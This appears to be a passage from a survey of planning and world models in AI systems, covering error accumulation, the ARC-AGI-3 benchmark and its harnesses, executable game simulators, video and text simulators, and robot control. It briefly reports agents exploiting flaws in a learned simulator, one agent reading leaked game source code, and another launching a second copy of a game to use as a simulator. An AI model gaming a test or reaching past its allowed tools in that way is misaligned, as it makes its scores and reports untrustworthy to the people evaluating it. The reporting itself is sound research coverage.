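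Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this explanation on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models an explicit rule for which disk to move. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its lowest 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves on move 12. Following this rule requires no planning, but accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

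They propose that a transformer gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant parts of its context, and that these small errors add up until one of them changes the output. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which the output can go wrong. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

For example, if r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. If the chance of error per move were constant and accuracy were still 63% at 100 moves, it would decline more gently, from 80% at 50 moves to 40% at 200. The formula fitted almost all of their results on eight tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists. The good fit doesn't rule out other causes, because the formula has two adjustable numbers, but it shows that a collapse in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model has stopped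 understanding the puzzle.

If small errors are the problem, checking each step should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using small models without extended reasoning. Each call to a model received only the current position and returned one move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

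1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each call is correct with probability p = 0.99, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 34% chance that every step is correct, and requiring a lead of four raises this to 99%. The method works only if people have already divided the task into steps and right answers are more common than wrong ones. If most calls share the same misconception, voting selects the wrong answer. Voting therefore corrects slips in carrying out a plan, but not a wrong plan.

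### A rhyme chosen in advance

All of these tests judge planning by what a model writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) looked for planning inside the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of the second line and then looked for a rhyme, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first.

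The researchers used a method that separates a network's activity into features, which are patterns that each match a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. As with the edited boards in Othello-GPT, the researchers then changed the activity to test whether it affected the output. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this did not rhyme. The words in the middle of the line also changed, so the chosen ending had shaped the words before it.

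This is direct evidence that a network trained to predict the next word can select a goal several words ahead and work towards it. But the plan covers only one line of verse, and the model does not have to track a changing state as it would in Blocksworld. Not all models plan this way. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised on the same rhyming task. On short programming problems it sometimes planned ahead and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar.

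## ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games. Unlike in Blocksworld, the agent is given neither the rules nor the goal, so it has to build its world model while it plays. In March 2026 the best language models scored below 1% on the hidden games. By September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. Both the models and their memory had improved, and much of the argument about the benchmark is over how to separate their effects on the scores.

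### 135 games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built the games in its own studio and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, sometimes as a short animation. Depending on what the game allows, it presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so the agent can take any amount of time to choose its next action.

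Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as gravity, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. In the public game FT09, for example, the player has to infer that small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026).

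Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on first encounter. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that most people can solve every game, although six or more testers finished many of them.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and reserves the last 55 for its annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. A high score on the public set is weak evidence of progress. To show this, the foundation released a program that gets 100% by replaying recorded human moves.

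### Scoring by the number of actions

For a level that the agent finishes in *a* actions, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished that level. If *h* is 10, an agent that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. (For very short solutions the printed formula gives up to 132%, while the paper's text puts the maximum at 115%.)

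Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on level 2, and gets stuck on level 4. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 30%

The total score is the average over all games, and no game can contribute more than 100%. Only actions inside the game count, not reasoning or running code. The official test also stops an agent that uses five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, which prevents it from finishing by slow trial and error.

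A score of 100% is well above ordinary human play, because testers who gave up or took longer than the median would score lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

### What went wrong in 160 runs

In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their attempts at the public games to explain these scores. Staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

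Most often, a model identified what an action did but never worked out the general rule. In the game cd82, the player must turn a bucket the right way and then dip it so that the paint reproduces a pattern shown in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus had identified the key that rotated the bucket, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint. It never worked out that it could combine these actions to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

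The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball into bricks. It wasted actions testing that theory and scored 0%. The models misidentified other games as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban.

Winning one level didn't always help with the next. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the false hypothesis that a click teleports the active character. The error didn't prevent a win there, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them, never recovered, and scored 2.04% for the game. Similarly, the taxi networks had incorrect street maps that worked until there was a detour.

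ARC Prize concluded that Opus compressed its observations into a confident but false theory, while GPT-5.5 had difficulty compressing them at all. This is a convincing description of these runs but a doubtful account of what the models could do. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.4, as a coding agent that could keep files and run Python. The agent finished every level of the game cd82 in seven of eight attempts.

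### The effect of memory

OpenAI began to suspect the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. The standard harness showed the model its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but deleted its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 grids, while the human baseline for the longest public level is 578 actions.

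OpenAI kept the reasoning in the context window and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the public set, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change. The changes only let the model remember what it has already worked out, and add no information about the games.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it keeps comparisons fair by using a standardised set-up for its official scores, without any provider's own settings. It also had reason to distrust harnesses, because one that researchers had developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but left it at 0% on another.

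This is a good objection to harnesses that have strategies for these games built in. It applies much less to retained reasoning, which contains no such help. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and keeps it available in its own products, so a test that discards it understates the performance users get. ARC Prize's set-up is still informative because it measures how well a model copes when it can remember only what it chooses to write down.

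In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and began to publish both kinds of score. It calls the harness that preserves private reasoning and uses compaction the "provider adapter". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games, where effort is the setting that controls how much the model reasons:

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
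|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning mattered a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. With the standard harness, low effort did worse than none. One plausible explanation is that a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons in private and that reasoning is not kept. The high-effort run cost $18,817 with the adapter and $40,705 with the standard harness.

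Astra's near-perfect score needed both a stronger model and a better memory, although *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits only the harness. The same two settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%, even on easier games, and Astra still doubled the previous record with the standard harness.

### Scores on the hidden games through 2026

The table lists results on the semi-private games. A dash means that no adapter score is available.

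| When | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

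The June figure comes from an ARC Prize post reproduced in Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the July record. The adapter cannot explain that jump, because ARC Prize had not yet introduced it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 also translated some games into algebra, including equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

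The December figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the standard harness, so the choice of harness can also affect which company appears ahead.

The contest runs under tighter conditions, with no internet access and limited hardware. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Earlier in the year, the same team won an interim prize with a small open model that played by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard (the final ranking uses a private one). It ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine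 hours. Its agents tested their ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that remained available after the context window filled up.

### Writing the game as a program

Some agents go further and write an executable world model of the whole game. The best-known early example is Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduced in July. Such an agent works roughly like this:

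1. It decides which parts of the grid are objects and which facts about them make up the state, such as the player's position and remaining energy.
2. It writes a function that takes the state and an action and returns the next state, along with another that draws the state as a 64 by 64 grid.
3. It replays every recorded move through the program and compares each predicted grid with the real one, cell by cell. This costs no game actions.
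4. At the first mismatch, it looks for the missing rule and repairs the code. It then replays the whole record again, since a repair that fixes one move can break the prediction for another.
5. Once the program reproduces the record, the agent searches inside it for a sequence of actions that completes the level.
6. It carries out the plan while comparing each result with the prediction. If they differ, it stops, adds the new observation to the record and goes back to the repair step.

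*Schema* (2026), a later paper on the system, includes a game in which stations restore the player's energy but each works only once. Suppose the agent has used one station so far and has written this rule:

if the player reaches a station: energy = 20
otherwise: energy = energy − 1

The rule reproduces every recorded move. The agent then plans a route that passes the same station twice. On the second visit, the program predicts an energy of 20, but the game shows 6. To repair the program, the agent has to record in the state which stations the player has already used. The first version left this out, just as the robot's model left out the lock on the door. Replaying the recorded moves could not reveal the omission because none of them involved a second visit.

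When the researchers switched off the comparison between prediction and result, the agent assumed the stations were reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after the first mismatch, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy. In ten games, 58% of the agent's actions came after a mismatch it had ignored.

The researchers also tested the agent without the search. At the start of one level, the program predicted all 252 recorded moves correctly, but the agent had to plan its routes itself and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. This illustrates Mitchell's point about maps, that even an accurate model needs something that can use it.

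Agents later discard a good deal of the knowledge they record. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that recorded 742 pieces of executable knowledge across the 25 public games and withdrew 143 of them.

Programs of this kind get near-perfect scores on the public set, but the conditions vary so much that the scores are hard to compare. Zeng and colleagues reported 98.98% after using a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80% and keeping the better result. *Algebraic World Model* reports 99.9%, but in 22 games the counted solution came after uncounted sessions in the same run, which human players did not get.

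*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) avoided both problems by running Claude Opus 5 in one fixed configuration. The run scored 100% and would have cost $778 at list prices. Wu also reports that an earlier perfect run was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the agent. When Wu removed the harness in another test, the agents rebuilt it.

### Does the agent need the program?

Rodionov tested how much of this machinery is necessary. Four versions of a coding agent played the public games:

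- The text version had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The program version also had to maintain an executable world model and a planner, in whatever form it liked.
- The simplified version received regular instructions to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
- The checked version received those instructions too, plus fixed templates and tools for replaying the record.

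All four could write and run short pieces of Python at any point. The table gives their scores on the public set. The GPT-5.6 Sol rows come from a follow-up that covered only two versions and used a slightly updated harness.

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
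| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

Requiring a program helped in only one of the four settings in the main study. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, maintaining a simulator took effort away from playing the game. The checked version scored highest in all four settings, but it used about two to three times as many tokens as the text version. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, it gained only two points. A better model or more reasoning often mattered more than the choice of version.

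At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 public levels with only the written description. It took 10,111 actions, compared with a total human baseline of 17,135. The checked version took 7,758 actions but used more than three times as many tokens.

So the strongest model in the study didn't have to be told to write a simulator. It may still have written code without being instructed to, and its description of the rules was itself a world model. The result fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which implies that a capable agent must have a world model but doesn't specify where the model is stored.

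The comparison is limited because each version played each game only once per setting, and luck affects the scores. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the checked version scored 4.8% on a game that it had solved perfectly with GPT-5.4. In a batch of runs that Rodionov discarded after a technical failure, an agent spent 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61. The templates and replay tools were also introduced together, so the study cannot show which of them helped.

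GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out after the games were made public, so the games may have been in their training data. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web access, partly because an earlier agent had apparently started a second copy of a game to use as a simulator. A model could still recognise a game from its appearance.

The study and OpenAI's figures together show how much the set-up affects the score. On the same 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 13.3% with the standard harness, 38.3% with its reasoning retained, and 96.0% as a coding agent that kept written notes. The first score was therefore a poor guide to what the model could do. Because the set-ups differ in several ways at once, the gains cannot be divided exactly between memory and tools.

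### Reading a near-perfect score

The hidden-set results are good evidence that current models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it. The semi-private games are sent to a company's servers during testing, so there is a small risk that they leak. Contest entries run offline, which removes this risk, and the winner still scored over 70% on fully private games, though with a system built for the purpose.

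Astra also appears, from its notes, to track the game's state and predict what its actions will do. In one public game, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists in order the changes to two coloured mechanisms. When ARC Prize let it write code, Astra built a maze solver for a game with guards. It then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what it saw.

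With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. The result is an advance in learning from little experience, though the measure excludes the cost of the model's thinking. The high-effort run cost about $340 per hidden game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt.

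Whether the ability carries over to other tasks is much less certain. Even if the test games are secret, a company could generate millions of similar games and train a model on them, which would leave the model less to work out for itself. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its earlier puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. During a test, Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number, although the prompt didn't mention this mapping.

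The games are also unusually well suited to building a world model. The same action in the same state always has the same result, the goal never changes, and a player can restart a level after a mistake. The agent has an exact record of everything it has seen, so it can check a rule against every past move. Few workplaces offer any of these conditions. Marcus expects Astra to have a lot of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer.

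ARC Prize similarly said from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence, and it repeated this when Astra achieved one. ARC Prize plans to launch its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

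## Simulators learned from video and text, and their use in robots

An agent can write a program that reproduces a grid game exactly, but nobody can write one that predicts how a towel will crumple or what an online shop will return for every search. Researchers simulate such environments by training a separate network on recordings of what happened after each action. Agents have learned complicated tasks in these simulators without interacting with the real environment. However, general language models, which have no such simulator, led one ranking of robot controllers in late 2026.

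### Predicting the next frame

A generative simulator produces the next video frame from recent frames and an action. Feeding each new frame back in creates a video that a person or an agent can steer.

Most video comes without a record of anyone's actions, so Google DeepMind's first Genie model (2024) learned its own action labels. During training, one part of the network encoded the change between two successive frames as one of eight codes, and another part predicted the second frame from that code and the earlier frames. In footage of platform games, the codes came to represent moves such as walking right or jumping. Genie 3 (2025) turned a text description into a scene that people could explore in real time for a few minutes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), another generative model, produces up to a minute of video and can help turn footage of real places into simulations for robots.

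A simulator needs more than convincing images to be useful for training an agent. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) says that models like Genie 3 do not yet reliably simulate the precise physics of how objects interact. Many also need several graphics processors to run one scene in real time, so the huge number of rollouts an agent needs takes a lot of computing. The paper's own system, Dreamer 4, runs on a single graphics processor but simulates only the video game Minecraft.

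### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Finding a diamond in Minecraft means gathering wood, making tools and using each tool to get the material for a better one. This takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier Dreamer learned by playing the game, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent found diamonds within 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of play. A robot that practised for so long would break a lot of crockery, so Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 only recordings, about 2,500 hours of people playing. It learned in three stages:

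1. One network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers from which it could rebuild the picture. A second, the dynamics model, learned to predict the next list from the earlier ones and the player's actions.
2. The researchers added small networks that predict what a player would do next on a given task and how much reward would follow.
3. The agent practised inside the dynamics model. Each rollout started from a recorded situation, and training made actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. The dynamics model stayed fixed.

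Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It beat an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data. But it found a diamond in only about 0.7% of attempts, so the result shows that the method can work, not that the agent is reliable yet. The trained agent also picks each action directly from its policy, as a model-free agent would, rather than using the simulator to plan.

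Dreamer 4 needed a record of the player's actions for only a small part of its video and could learn most of the game's workings from the rest. This may be the most important result for robots, because robot recordings that include every motor command are scarce, while ordinary video is plentiful.

### How errors grow and how agents exploit them

Suppose every step of a rollout adds an error of ε, and the environment multiplies any existing error by L. After n steps, the total error is

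eₙ = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply nε if L = 1. Take ε = 1 millimetre and 100 steps. For a ball settling into a bowl, L might be 0.9, and the error levels off at about 1 centimetre. With L = 1 it reaches 10 centimetres. For balls that keep colliding, even L = 1.05 gives 2.6 metres. The same simulator can therefore be dependable for one task and useless for another.

Hafner and colleagues reduced the buildup of errors in long generated videos in two ways. Many video generators remove noise from an image by predicting the direction in which to change it. This left small errors that accumulated from frame to frame, so Dreamer 4 predicts the clean result instead. The researchers also slightly corrupt the past frames it receives, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own output. Liu and colleagues used a similar technique for planetary orbits.

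Prediction errors do more damage when an agent uses the predictions to choose among many plans, because the plan with the highest predicted score tends to be one whose score is too high. If 1,000 plans are equally good and their predicted scores have independent errors, typically of one point, the best-looking plan will appear about 3.2 points better than it is.

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulator of a level from the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but these did not work in the real game. When the simulator's predictions contained almost no randomness, agents survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulator but 193 in the game, no better than random play. More randomness made the simulator harder to exploit, and agents then averaged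 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the game.

Dreamer 4 has two features that should limit such cheating. Its training penalises the agent for straying too far from what the recorded players did, which keeps it near situations the simulator was trained on but leaves it less room to discover something no player tried. The training also considers only whether a result was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so one wildly inflated reward cannot dominate.

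### Whether video models learn physical law

For *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulated clips of simple shapes that moved and collided according to known laws. At speeds within the training range, the generated motion was almost exactly right. Outside that range, the errors were roughly ten times as large, and neither more data nor larger networks helped much. A network trained only on clips of fast balls tended to speed up slow ones.

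The networks seemed to copy the most similar training clip. Networks trained on balls of one colour and squares of another would turn a ball into a square if it had the squares' colour. They did much better on new combinations of objects that had appeared in training. The share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10% as the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60.

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) compared videos from commercial generators with footage of real experiments, such as pouring liquids and colliding objects. The models' grasp of physics was poor, and the most realistic-looking videos were not the most physically accurate. Newer generators have replaced all the models in both studies, so the scores are out of date. The finding about realism still matters because it means watching a demonstration is a bad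 way to judge whether a simulator is fit for training a robot.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun thinks predicting every detail of a video is the wrong goal. In a lecture at a computer-vision conference in September 2026, he dismissed pixel prediction as a false problem, according to 雷峰网's report *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. When a car drives past a tree, the car's path is fairly predictable, but the fluttering of each leaf is not. A network trained to predict every pixel has to predict the leaves too, although a driver doesn't need to know how they move.

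His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts an abstract description instead. An encoder E turns each image x into a list of numbers called its representation. A predictor P takes the present representation and an action a, and predicts the next representation. Training reduces the difference

‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖

The encoder can leave out the leaves, since dropping an unpredictable detail makes this difference smaller. Dreamer 4 also predicts lists of numbers rather than pixels, but its lists have to contain enough information to rebuild the picture.

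An encoder could make the difference zero by giving every image the same representation, but it would then be useless. JEPA designs therefore need a way to prevent this collapse. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), for instance, uses training that forces the representations to spread out evenly in all directions.

LeCun also argues from the amount of data. Dina reports that in a talk in Paris in July, he said a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. He has often estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at some two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is suggestive but crude. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text records what people thought worth writing down,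 so a byte of vision and a byte of text are not equally informative.

A stronger argument for leaving out detail, that trying to predict uncertain details produces blurry images, applies less to current video generators than to older networks. When a leaf could move left or right, an older network predicted the average of the two, which was a blur. Current generators produce one plausible future in sharp detail. The part of LeCun's objection that still applies is mostly about efficiency, which experiments can measure.

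*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, is the best-known experiment. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the representations of hidden parts of the video. Meta then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, with no rewards or labelled tasks. The system receives a picture of the goal and uses the predictor to compare many sequences of movements. It chooses the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to that of the goal. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new image and repeats the search.

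The system ran on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. Guided by pictures of the intermediate steps, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan. The result is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks are very easy by the standards of a year later.

Balestriero's LeWAM trains the predictor and a policy together. The policy generates possible movements, and the predictor predicts where they lead. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on contact-heavy tasks and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long ones, while planning 32.3 times faster. The lower success rate on long tasks is consistent with errors still growing over a rollout. When trained to imitate demonstrations, LeWAM was competitive with established methods but not clearly better. LeCun has also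 worked with Ying Wang and others at New York University on a world model that adjusts during planning when, for example, an object is lighter than expected, according to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026).

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has shown much less. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) says preprints from LeCun's circle support the JEPA approach but find that current models are still brittle. In 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*, an AMI researcher claims that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative simulators. But AMI has kept its technical progress largely secret, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. The evidence for LeCun's approach so far comes from academic papers, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has progressed beyond them.

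### Simulators made of text

A language model can also serve as a simulator if the environment consists of text. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to predict an environment's next response from the history of an agent's actions. They used five environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an imitation online shop (WebShop) and one that imitates the output of software tools. The training data came from GPT-4o acting in each one, with 40,000 runs in the first three, 70,000 in the shop and 160,000 single exchanges in the last.

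The first two columns show how often a model predicted the next response word for word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given three examples, while Qwen2.5-7B had the full training. For the last two columns, seven agents worked either in the real environment or in the trained Qwen simulator. The researchers then took the actions from the simulator and replayed them in the real environment.

| Environment | Claude, three examples | Trained Qwen | Agents' real success | Success of replayed actions |
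|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77% | 99.9% | 62% | 59% |
| SciWorld | 73% | 98.6% | 45% | 41% |
| TextWorld | 49% | 71% | 99% | 92% |
| WebShop | 57% | 79% | 30% | 20% |

A small trained model easily beat a much larger one given only a few examples. In ALFWorld, the small model's errors would spoil only about 4% of 30-step runs, and the replayed actions did almost as well as real ones. TextWorld shows that matching the exact wording is too strict a test, since a simulator can describe the right state in different words. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator had the advantage of a full description of the starting state, including things hidden from the agent, such as the contents of closed drawers.

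The shop was harder because its search results depend on a catalogue that nobody could infer from the conversation. With GPT-4o as the agent, the replayed actions did only 56% as well as actions taken in the real shop. Starting the simulation with real search results raised this to nearly 100%. The simulator evidently modelled the shop's workings well and lacked only the catalogue, which a tool call can supply.

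One way agents benefited from the simulators was by checking an action before taking it. In WebShop, buying something ends the task, so the agent could first simulate the purchase and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%. More checking often helped less. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's rate fell to 26% and GPT-5's to 51.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks push the agent into situations that its training runs did not cover. An agent that repeats the check until the simulator predicts success is also more likely to act on a wrong prediction.

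Simulated experience could replace some real experience too. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful simulated runs did as well as one trained on 1,000 real runs, and an agent trained on both did better. But the simulator had learned from tens of thousands of real runs, so the method saves effort only if people can reuse the simulator many times or already have recordings of real runs.

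All of these gains were limited by the range of behaviour in the simulator's training data. A simulator trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour worked badly for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that made odder choices. In SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions did only 49% as well as its real ones. Training the simulator on the same number of runs, but from four different agents, raised this to 81%. However, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 92% to 82%, and GPT-4o-mini's ratios rest on few successful runs. Still, the pattern resembles that of the taxi networks, which coped with detours only if they had trained on varied routes. An agent needs a simulator most when it is about to make a mistake, but a simulator trained only on competent agents has few examples of mistakes to learn from.

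### Robots in late 2026

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Unlike a simulator, this vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), it succeeded 30% to 100% more often than its predecessor across more than 200 real tasks, depending on the kind of task, and worked 20% to 30% faster.

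Some success rates rose sharply, from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Multi-fingered hands had been a weak point. In July the previous model succeeded 36% of the time at screwing in a light bulb and 44% at tying a rubbish bag, compared with 89.6% at precise insertion with a simple gripper, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

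The model was also used on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line required, with a 96% success rate. A second model kept track of the overall job. The company did not publish the number of trials, the duration or the line speed, so the success rate is hard to interpret. If the rate is per bracket and errors are independent, a robot would complete a set of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time, and someone would have to deal with the other sets.

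General language models have improved even faster. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

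GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart, and every model could walk to a goal without disturbing a package. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. The models did far worse at household chores. Together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. LeCun's complaint about chores that a ten-year-old can do still fits these results.

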